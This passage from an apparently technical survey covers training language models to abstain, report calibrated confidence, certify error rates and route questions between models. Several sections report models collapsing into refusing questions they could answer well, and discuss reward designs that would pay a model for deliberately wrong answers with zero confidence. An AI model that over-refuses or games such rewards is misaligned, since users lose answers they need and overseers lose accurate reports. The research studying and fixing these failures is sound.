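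The proof covers an idealised decision layer with four adjustable numbers, trained by following the exact average gradient in very small steps. Che and colleagues extend it to models that generate text, but the full result requires separate parameters for the content of answers and refusals, and ordinary language models use the same parameters for both. The proof also leaves out several features of practical training, such as limits on the size of each update. The case for collapse in real models therefore depends on experiments.

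### How group normalisation changes the threshold

The analysis so far assumes that training follows the stated penalty. GRPO may not. Suppose only one of the G replies in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions. If the answer's reward is r, then

group average = r / G,

group standard deviation = |r|√(G − 1) / G,

advantage of the answer = ±√(G − 1).

When one response in a group answers and the rest abstain, its advantage is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. In a group of eight, a lone right answer therefore gets +2.65 and a lone wrong answer gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 100.

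When answers are this rare, the average update toward answering is proportional to q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, where q is the model's chance of being right. The model therefore learns to answer whenever q is above 0.5, even though a penalty of 4.5 is meant to set the threshold at 0.82. On a question with a 70% chance of success, answering has an expected reward of −0.65 under the stated rule, but GRPO reinforces it.

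For questions with a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.82, the penalty still discourages answering, as intended, when a group contains many answers, but training encourages answering when answers are rare. The two effects balance at an answer rate on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. How often the model answers these questions therefore depends on the group size, which developers often choose based on how much compute it requires.

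Skipping groups in which every reply earned the same reward, as some versions of GRPO do, doesn't help. Each update changes the model more but requires more samples, so the expected effect of the reward per sample is the same.

Che and colleagues checked these predictions by training only a small decision layer on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 1.5B. They tested penalties of 1, 4 and 9 points with group sizes of 64 and 256, and found that the size of the penalty made no difference once answers were rare enough. They have not shown the shift in threshold while training a whole language model.

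### Collapse in 1.5B and 7B models

For their main experiments, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on trivia questions, with a threshold of 0.82. To satisfy the first condition, they used a mixture in which the model had been right 15% to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The model had to start each reply with a symbol for either answering or refusing. They compared each reply's reward with the average of the others but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the normalisation effect could not have caused a collapse.

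The researchers then tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to less than 0.01, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. All three runs gave the same result.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The reward on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to refuse the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

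Qwen2.5 7B started out more cautious. When given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer. Within ten steps it also collapsed into abstaining almost every time, and its answer probability stayed at about 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It partly recovered at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. This was a single run, and few developers would continue training for thousands of steps hoping for a recovery.

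### Removing the option to abstain during training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every training question and estimate its confidence, c, that the answer is right. The system abstains only after training, when c is below the threshold. The reward is

2 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − c)²,

where the outcome is also 1 or 0. The last term is based on the Brier score, which on average is best when c equals the true chance of being right. Since the model always gives a confidence estimate, the factor a(1 − a) never appears.

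The first term, which rewards right answers, has to be large enough that the model can't gain by answering wrongly. With the confidence term alone, a well-calibrated model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.79, but it could score 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Any weight above 1 on right answers removes this incentive, and the researchers used 2.

On the same set, the 1.5B model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B model, again in a single run, reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

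In these runs, a small linear layer computed the confidence from the model's activations after the question. The model did not state its confidence in words, so the experiments don't show that the repair would work for a chatbot that does.

### Why the three-way reward often works

Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues trained models with rewards like these and saw no runaway refusal. Che and colleagues offer two explanations. First, both studies used a penalty of one point, for which the intended threshold is already 0.5, so normalisation does not distort it. Second, runaway refusal can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, which may not have been true of the two studies' training questions, especially when the models could consult documents.

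The second explanation is plausible for some of the results. Before training, Llama with documents got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong on CRAG, one of the four question sets in *TruthRL*. But Qwen without documents got 35.3% right and 64.5% wrong after two-way training had taught it to answer almost everything. After three-way training, it got 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong, so it had learned fairly well which questions to answer. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, the first condition for collapse was met, but the collapse did not happen.

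The smaller penalty may also help explain this. In the earlier example with 80% hard questions, reducing the penalty from 4.5 points to 1 lowers the average loss from 2.36 points to 0.22, while the gain from answering an easy question increases. The push towards refusing is then much weaker, although it still exists. A one-point penalty does not guarantee that a model will avoid collapsing into refusal, since the abstention trap that Gao and colleagues describe occurred with the same three-way reward. The collapse was not universal even there, as the three-way model in their main results still answered 46% of Natural Questions.

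The search agents provide a harder test because Zhang and colleagues also tried large constant rewards for abstaining. An abstention reward of 0.8 is equivalent to a four-point penalty for a wrong answer, and it makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. The fine-tuned agent was right only about 55% of the time when it answered nearly everything, so answering every question would have earned less than always abstaining. Yet the agent settled at 44.1% abstention and did not collapse. Unlike the models in the collapse experiments, it could search and reason before deciding whether to answer, which may have made easy and hard questions easier to separate.

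The agent did not learn the intended threshold either. Only 74.7% of its answers were right, although a threshold of 0.8 should have produced more than 80%. Raising the reward from 0.6 to 0.8 increased abstention by two percentage points and left the accuracy of its answers unchanged. Developers can evidently train a model with a high penalty without making it abstain on every question, but they can't assume that the penalty will produce the intended threshold.

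## Training models to report confidence and applying the threshold afterwards

When abstaining is part of training, developers have to choose the penalty for a wrong answer before they know who will use the model. Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence as a way to prevent collapse. This also lets the user or the surrounding system choose the threshold later. With the same model, a quiz app could show answers with a confidence above 0.5, and a pharmacy only those above 0.95.

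This only works if the reported number is a good estimate, so the training reward has to favour accurate reports.

### Why squared error favours the true probability

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

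The second term on the right does not depend on q. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The difference between report and outcome has to be squared because the plain difference would give an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

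### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this score with an ordinary reward for right answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

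The first term, as in the reward of Che and colleagues, removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. If the model reports q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true probability.

Damani and colleagues prove that the same holds for any bounded proper score, as long as the weight on correctness is large enough. This fails for the logarithmic score, which is proper but unbounded. If it replaced the squared error, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.19 for its best attempt, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

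The formula p² also means RLCR gives little reward for progress on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A plain correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases.

A short calculation connects this reward to the answer threshold. Terven and colleagues award 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, which makes the threshold τ. Suppose a system releases an answer whenever q exceeds τ, and τ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is then

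½[c − (q − c)²],

which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model as if it did not know the user's threshold and every threshold were equally likely.

Thresholds above 0.9 get a tenth of the weight in this average. If the true probability is 0.95, reporting 0.99 raises the expected squared error by only 0.0016. But for a user who loses 49 points per wrong answer, the threshold is 0.98, so a model that reports 0.99 would answer, and the user would lose 1.5 points on average.

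### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The table gives results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and average results on six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten confidence bands. "Correctness only" means training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

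| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
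| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Token probability ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, and a calibration curve could have corrected the scale of those probabilities. On the other datasets, RLCR's ranking was clearly the best.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was prompted to skip the analysis, and skipping it shortened the model's replies by more than half.

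A calibration error of 0.21 on the other sets is still large. The model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 1, so at least some of those confidences were too high.

Results in mathematics were more mixed. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. Fine-tuning first on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

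### Rewarding the ranking

Luo and colleagues argue that, if the goal is to select reliable answers, training should reward the ranking directly. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), is based on AURC and works as follows:

1. Sample 32 replies to each of 48 questions and pool all 1,536.
2. Rank the pooled replies by stated confidence, from lowest to highest.
3. Give the reply at rank r, out of N, the weight 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).
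4. Reward a right answer with plus its weight and a wrong answer with minus its weight.
5. Compare each reply's reward with the average for the same question, and update the model as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

With four answers, the weights are:

| Rank | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least confident) | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/4 + 1/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 | 1.08 |
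| 4 (most confident) | 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 | 2.08 |

These sums measure how much a mistake at each rank adds to the risk-coverage curve. If the most confident answer is wrong, it counts as one error in one answer, then one in two, one in three and one in four as coverage grows. A mistake in the least confident answer counts only at full coverage, as one error in four. With one wrong answer among the four, the rewards add up to 3.5 if it is the least confident and −0.17 if it is the most confident.

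AURC only penalises mistakes, so a confident right answer would get no more reward than a lucky guess. Luo and colleagues therefore gave right answers a positive reward.

However, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of (2p − 1) times its weight, which is highest at the top of the ranking if p is above 0.5 and at the bottom if p is below 0.5. Training therefore pushes answers with a 55% chance of being right and answers with a 95% chance towards maximum confidence, although the push is nine times as strong for the 95% answers. This may be one reason why RLSR's confidence is poorly calibrated.

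Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. They tested it on two versions of HotpotQA and on the six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy of top 10% | Other sets: AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 59.1% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 52.6% |
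| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 62.0% |

RLSR had the best AURC in both settings. Its lead was smaller after training on mathematics, where it scored 0.24 to RLCR's 0.26 on mathematics and 0.45 to RLCR's 0.47 on other subjects.

The comparison probably understates what RLCR can do. On the ordinary HotpotQA questions, 54% of the more confident half of answers from Luo and colleagues' RLCR model were right, while the original RLCR model got 62% of all its answers right. Luo and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may partly explain their model's lower accuracy.

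RLSR's advantage on other subjects also depended on the batch size. With 32 questions per batch instead of 48, its AURC on those subjects rose from 0.41 to 0.47, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.46. Almost all of the decline in performance was in mathematics. Luo and colleagues suspect that the extra updates from using smaller batches made the model forget some of its mathematics.

The strongest competitor was a simpler method that took the correctness-only model and measured confidence by agreement among eight answers. Luo and colleagues found that its AURC was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the other sets, better than RLSR's stated confidence in both cases. An RLSR model trained to rank by agreement did only slightly better, at 0.35 and 0.37. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) likewise found that RLCR's stated confidence ranked questions less reliably than a score based on the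 meaning of the answers. The main advantage of RLSR's stated confidence is therefore that it needs one answer per question instead of eight.

### Is calibration necessary or sufficient?

Luo and colleagues say that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. Their results support this if calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average. RLCR had a much lower calibration error than RLSR but a worse AURC. RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 on questions that all three trained models answered correctly and 0.39 on questions that all three got wrong. Those averages are realistic for a model that is right less than half the time, but they hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. RLSR's averages were further apart, at 0.89 and 0.52.

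However, Chow's result implies that calibration is sufficient for good selection if confidence equals the true probability for each individual question. RLCR's reward also favors this stronger kind of calibration, because the Brier score includes grouping loss. RLCR's weak ranking in these experiments is therefore a failure to reach its objective, which is compatible with good selection.

Whether calibration is necessary depends on how the user sets the cutoff. A hospital that wants to automate the most reliable 10% of answers only needs confidence scores that rank the answers well. If it instead calculates a threshold of 0.8 from the penalty for a mistake, each score has to be a realistic probability that the answer is correct, or the hospital has to convert it into one using questions with known answers.

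Luo and colleagues tested a third option, choosing a cutoff to reach a target accuracy. They set a target of 75% on medical exam questions, of which the HotpotQA-trained models got 57% to 59% right. They chose each cutoff on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. No cutoff brought the correctness-only model to 75%. RLCR reached 81.0% on the first set but only 72.2% on the second, where it released 1.4% of its answers. RLSR reached 78.9% on both sets and released 3.0% of its answers.

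Luo and colleagues describe RLSR's lead on the test questions as large, but the percentages come from only 18 answers by RLCR, 13 of them right, and 38 by RLSR, 30 of them right. If one more of RLCR's 18 answers had been right, it would have exceeded the target. RLSR's result is weak evidence that its error rate is below 25%, because a model with a true error rate of 35% would make eight or fewer mistakes in 38 answers about one time in twenty.

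A stricter procedure accepts a cutoff only if held-out data give strong statistical evidence that the error rate is within the limit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied such a procedure to unfamiliar question sets with a 20% error limit. None of five baseline methods had a cutoff that qualified, so their certified coverage was zero. Starting from a model fine-tuned with CalibSFT raised coverage to between 16.8% and 22.8%, which still means withholding more than three-quarters of the answers.

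### Building selection into fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also take selection into account. An early example is ASPIRE, which Google Research's *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs* describes in three stages. ASPIRE first trains a small set of added parameters on the task while keeping the language model fixed. It then samples the model's answers, and finally trains the model to evaluate them.

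SelectLLM, by Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026), combines training the model and deciding which questions it should answer in a single process. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all training questions, whereas SelectLLM optimises performance on the questions the model would answer rather than decline. What the model learns therefore depends on which questions those are.

An objective like this must also reward coverage, because minimising the loss on covered questions alone would favour covering as few as possible. Suppose the losses on four questions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.0. The average loss is 0.8 if the model covers all four, 0.15 if it covers the first two and 0.1 if it covers only the first. Mao and colleagues describe their aim as balancing coverage and utility. They report better abstention than standard baselines on trivia, common-sense and medical questions,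 with accuracy staying high.

### Announcing the payoffs in a prompt

A prompt can influence whether a model abstains, without any training. I-CALM, a prompting method by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), asks the model for a confidence score and tells it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also includes five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The model decides whether to answer, and if it abstains, the researchers ask for its best guess to find out whether it would have been right.

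I-CALM was compared with a cutoff on stated confidence on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The cutoff was set so that both methods answered the same share of questions.

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk, I-CALM | Selective risk, confidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

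I-CALM helped Llama considerably, made little difference for Gemini and did worse than the cutoff for GPT-5 mini. It was more useful than simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, which made Llama decline 99.8% of the questions.

None of the models followed the announced payoffs closely. If p is the probability of being correct, answering is worth more than abstaining when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7. A model that applied this threshold correctly would be wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions it answered. The three models averaged 0.29, 0.36 and −0.03 points per answer, so each would have scored more by abstaining on every question.

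Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs, using a prompt that left out the principles. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 moves the threshold from 0.7 to 0.994, but selective risk barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points, it was always better than answering, but the model answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

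Removing the payoffs from the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76%, removing the principles raised it to 68%, and removing the request for a confidence score lowered it to 25%. Each removal also made abstention less concentrated on the questions that the model would have got wrong. Announced payoffs can therefore make a model more cautious, but a user who needs a particular threshold has more control by applying a cutoff outside the model.

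### When one number can serve many thresholds

If confidence is calibrated on the questions a user asks, the same reported confidence can be used with any penalty for mistakes. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 should go to users who lose 1 or 3 points for a mistake, whose thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, but not to one who loses 9, whose threshold is 0.9. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) combines a confidence estimator with a separate rule that sets the threshold from the value of abstaining correctly. If confidence is reliable only for ranking answers, all users can still use the same reported number, but each has to find a cutoff using questions similar to their own.

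A single confidence score is much less useful if it hardly varies. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, so any threshold below 90 would have released every answer. Rescaling the scores doesn't help. When Luo and colleagues rescaled the correctness-only model's confidence on the medical questions, values between 0.5 and 1 moved into the range 0.50 to 0.62 and stayed in the same order.

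A single probability of being correct also doesn't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. Suppose a model recommends a drug dose with a confidence of 0.95. If the dose is wrong, it could be slightly too low or ten times too high. A doctor would need to know the probability of each error, and a threshold on the overall confidence can't provide that.

Sometimes the best answer depends on the threshold. A model might give a particular date for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday a 30% chance of being right and "in autumn" a 90% chance. A user who wants a guess would prefer the date, while a user who must avoid mistakes would prefer the season. If the model reports only the date with a confidence of 0.3, the second user gets no answer, although the model had a useful one. To serve both users, the model would have to report several answers with separate confidences, or know the threshold before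 it answers.

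## Separate answer checkers and handing questions on

Instead of training a model to abstain or report its confidence, a developer can leave the model unchanged and add a second component, called a checker. The model answers every question, and the checker estimates the chance that each answer is right. If the estimate is too low, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the answer. Training the checker can't make the model's answers worse, because it doesn't change the model, but checking takes extra computation after every answer.

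### A trained checker compared with reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues tried both approaches on Qwen3-14B with reasoning mode off. They had the model answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times and graded the 8,000 answers by exact match with a list of accepted ones. Their checker is a copy of the same model with a small set of added weights, which they trained to predict whether an answer is right. They compared it with the original model's P(True). They fitted curves on 500 other questions to turn both scores into probabilities, and released an answer if its probability exceeded the threshold.

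They also trained the model with reinforcement learning to choose between answering and "IDK", using a reward that depends on the threshold stated in the prompt. Four variants differed in how many replies they compared at a time and in whether the model trained on each question at one threshold or three. In a control variant, the prompt stated different thresholds but the reward always used 0.75.

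The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. The table averages the results at the two thresholds. The score is the average number of points per question.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
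| RL, groups of 4, one threshold | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| RL, groups of 8, one threshold | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| RL, groups of 8, three thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| RL, groups of 8, fixed reward | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Calibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
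| Trained checker | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Out of every 100 TriviaQA questions, the checker released about 26 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones, while P(True) released about 16 right answers and 4.6 wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.65, the two had similar coverage, but the checker had a lower error rate (16.2% against 23.0%). At 0.85, P(True) released two of 2,000 answers, while the checker released 21% of the 2,000, and 11.3% of those it released were wrong.

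The checker improved because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 versus 0.78 for P(True). When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 graded answers only to fit a new curve to P(True), which keeps the ranking the same, the results hardly changed.

None of the reinforcement-learning variants scored as well on TriviaQA as calibrated P(True). The differences between variants changed sign from one training run to another, so the study doesn't show which design is best. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points, whether or not the reward depended on the threshold.

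One possible reason is that a higher threshold lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount. If all eight replies in a group are answers, subtracting the group average cancels the change. The threshold therefore affects learning only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

The comparison doesn't show that checkers are better in general, because the two methods got different amounts of training. The checker learned from all 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement-learning run used 504, after the researchers halved the number to save time. Even so, a reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, while a checker run took about 40 minutes, plus less than two hours to prepare answers for all the checkers. With this much training the checker was the better choice, but longer reinforcement learning might have done as well.

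On NQ-Open, which is drawn from Natural Questions, the checker beat P(True) but scored worse than abstaining on everything. Strict grading accounts for part of the loss. One person, working from labels proposed by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 replies from both datasets. Exact matching had marked 62 of them wrong, and the reviewer judged 40 of those correct. The sample was not representative, so it doesn't give an overall error rate for the grader. Correcting only the reviewed labels raised the checker's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004.

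### What a statistical guarantee covers

At a threshold of 0.65, fewer than 35% of released answers should be wrong. But on NQ-Open, 63% of the answers released by calibrated P(True) were wrong, because Terven and colleagues had fitted its calibration curve to a different dataset, TriviaQA. A fitted curve only estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so some researchers have looked for thresholds with a mathematical guarantee.

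CIC, a method by Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limits selective risk. It takes a set of questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and for each possible cutoff counts the answers released, n, and the wrong ones among them, k. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The simplest such bound is

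k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. CIC picks the cutoff that releases the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit. If no cutoff qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

The choice of bound matters greatly at strict limits. With δ = 0.05 and a 5% limit, the formula above requires 600 released answers with no mistakes, while the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities, requires only 59. *COIN* (2025) had already used the Clopper–Pearson bound to choose cutoffs this way.

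Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy as the score and 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. With the exact bound and a 5% error limit, the method released 72% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and 4.2% of those were wrong. It released 24% of Qwen2.5 3B's answers, and no cutoff qualified in 34 of the 100 splits. For Vicuna 7B, no cutoff qualified in 99 splits. Zong and colleagues found that certifying a 10% error limit for GPT-5 mini on PopQA meant releasing no answers.

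The proof behind CIC divides δ among all the cutoffs it tries, because each one could pass by chance. The experiments use the full δ for every cutoff. Dong and Shinnou justify this as testing the cutoffs in sequence, but a sequential test has to stop at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues after one. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover their results. On CommonsenseQA, CIC found a qualifying cutoff for Vicuna 13B in only 14 splits, and the model's average error rate in those splits was 5.5%, above the limit.

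Conformal abstention (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*) bounds a different quantity, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. A system that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong meets a 5% limit, although half of its answers are wrong. Abstaining more often always lowers this share, so a strict limit is much easier to meet than with CIC.

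The rule is also simple. With n calibration questions, the system uses the lowest confidence cutoff for which

(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 999 questions and a 5% limit, it may release up to 49 wrong answers. The basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set can exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give stricter versions that hold with high probability for the developer's particular set.

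Both guarantees depend on the grader. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference, which gave Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 88.5%. Another study, described earlier, measured 68.4% for the slightly older Llama 3 8B. Differences in prompts and questions may explain some of this gap, but lenient grading probably contributes. A guarantee based on lenient grading leaves out some of the mistakes a user would count.

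Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their graders by hand. On 100 long answers, a common word-overlap score made 45 mistakes, while a language model used as a judge made 4. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five points higher on average than their judge measured.

### Why a change in the questions breaks the guarantee

CIC and conformal abstention both assume exchangeability, which roughly means that users' questions are statistically indistinguishable from the calibration questions. Suppose 90% of the released answers are to routine questions, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are to unusual ones, with a 30% error rate. Selective risk is then 4.8%, just within a 5% limit. If unusual questions grow to 30% of the released answers, the risk rises to 10.4%, even though the model, the scores and the cutoff have not changed.

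Updating the model can also break the guarantee. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that updates its model every week on its own cases. Each update changes both the confidence scores and how often answers with a given score are wrong. They note that methods with a cutoff fixed in advance then either lose their guarantee or abstain.

Their alternative keeps testing each cutoff while the system is in use. It starts a running total at 1 for each cutoff and multiplies it after every answer that the cutoff would release. With a 5% limit and a typical setting, a right answer multiplies the total by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If the cutoff is unsafe, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the cutoff is safe. Reaching it takes about 122 right answers in a row, and testing several cutoffs at once requires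 a higher total.

This guarantee holds at every moment, not only on average, but it allows some excess over the limit, which shrinks as the system releases more answers. It also assumes that the error rate at an approved cutoff doesn't drift too far. In the experiments, which included sixteen deliberately difficult orderings of the questions, this method was the only one of ten that always met the paper's standard for controlling risk and still released answers in every setting.

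The method needs an automatic check of every answer, such as a rule that flags unsafe drug doses. If the check is available before an answer is released, an operator could withhold any answer that fails. The method therefore seems most useful when the check is available only after release.

In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) instead adjust the cutoff using users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Each rating gives information about many cutoffs, because if a user rejects an answer with a score of 0.7, every cutoff up to 0.7 would have released the same mistake. Their method allows the questions to change in any way, and the amount by which selective risk can exceed the limit shrinks over time. But the guarantee is weak for the first few hundred answers, and the method counts only the errors that users notice and report.

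### Sending questions to a stronger model

A withheld answer need not end in "I don't know", since the system can pass the question to a larger model. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, train a small model to signal when this is worthwhile. Their method, Self-REF, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one meaning "confident" and one meaning "unconfident", and works as follows:

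1. The model answers the training questions.
2. The researchers attach the confident token to each right answer and the unconfident token to each wrong one.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples. They exclude the words of the wrong answers from the training signal, so that the model learns to doubt those answers without learning to repeat them.
4. For a new question, the confidence score is P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident)). The system sends the question on if the score is below a cutoff.

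The next table shows the share of questions that Llama 3 8B had to send to Llama 3 70B for the pair to match the larger model's accuracy.

| Question set | Accuracy of 70B alone | Sent on, confidence tokens | Sent on, token probability after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.9% | 39% | 90% |
| OpenbookQA | 78.1% | 49% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 81.9% | 65% | 70% |
| MedQA | 62.2% | 40% | 80% |

On MMLU, token probability had a better Brier score than confidence tokens (0.21 against 0.32) but required passing on more than twice as many questions. With Mistral 7B as the small model, confidence tokens required passing on 50% to 75% of questions.

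These shares would probably be higher against a larger model trained for the same task, because the researchers fine-tuned only the small model, which could then answer some questions that the 70B model got wrong. When they trained on OpenbookQA instead, the share of MMLU questions that had to be sent on rose from 39% to 70% for Llama and from 70% to 75% for Mistral. Chuang and colleagues describe the loss from switching datasets as slight, which fits Mistral's result better than Llama's.

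### Choosing a model before it answers

Confidence tokens appear only after the small model has answered, so the system pays for that attempt even when it discards the result. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoid this by using their probes, which predict success from the question alone with moderate accuracy. They trained one for each of five options: Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning levels. The system picks the option with the highest value of

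predicted chance of success − λ × cost,

where cost is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much it matters.

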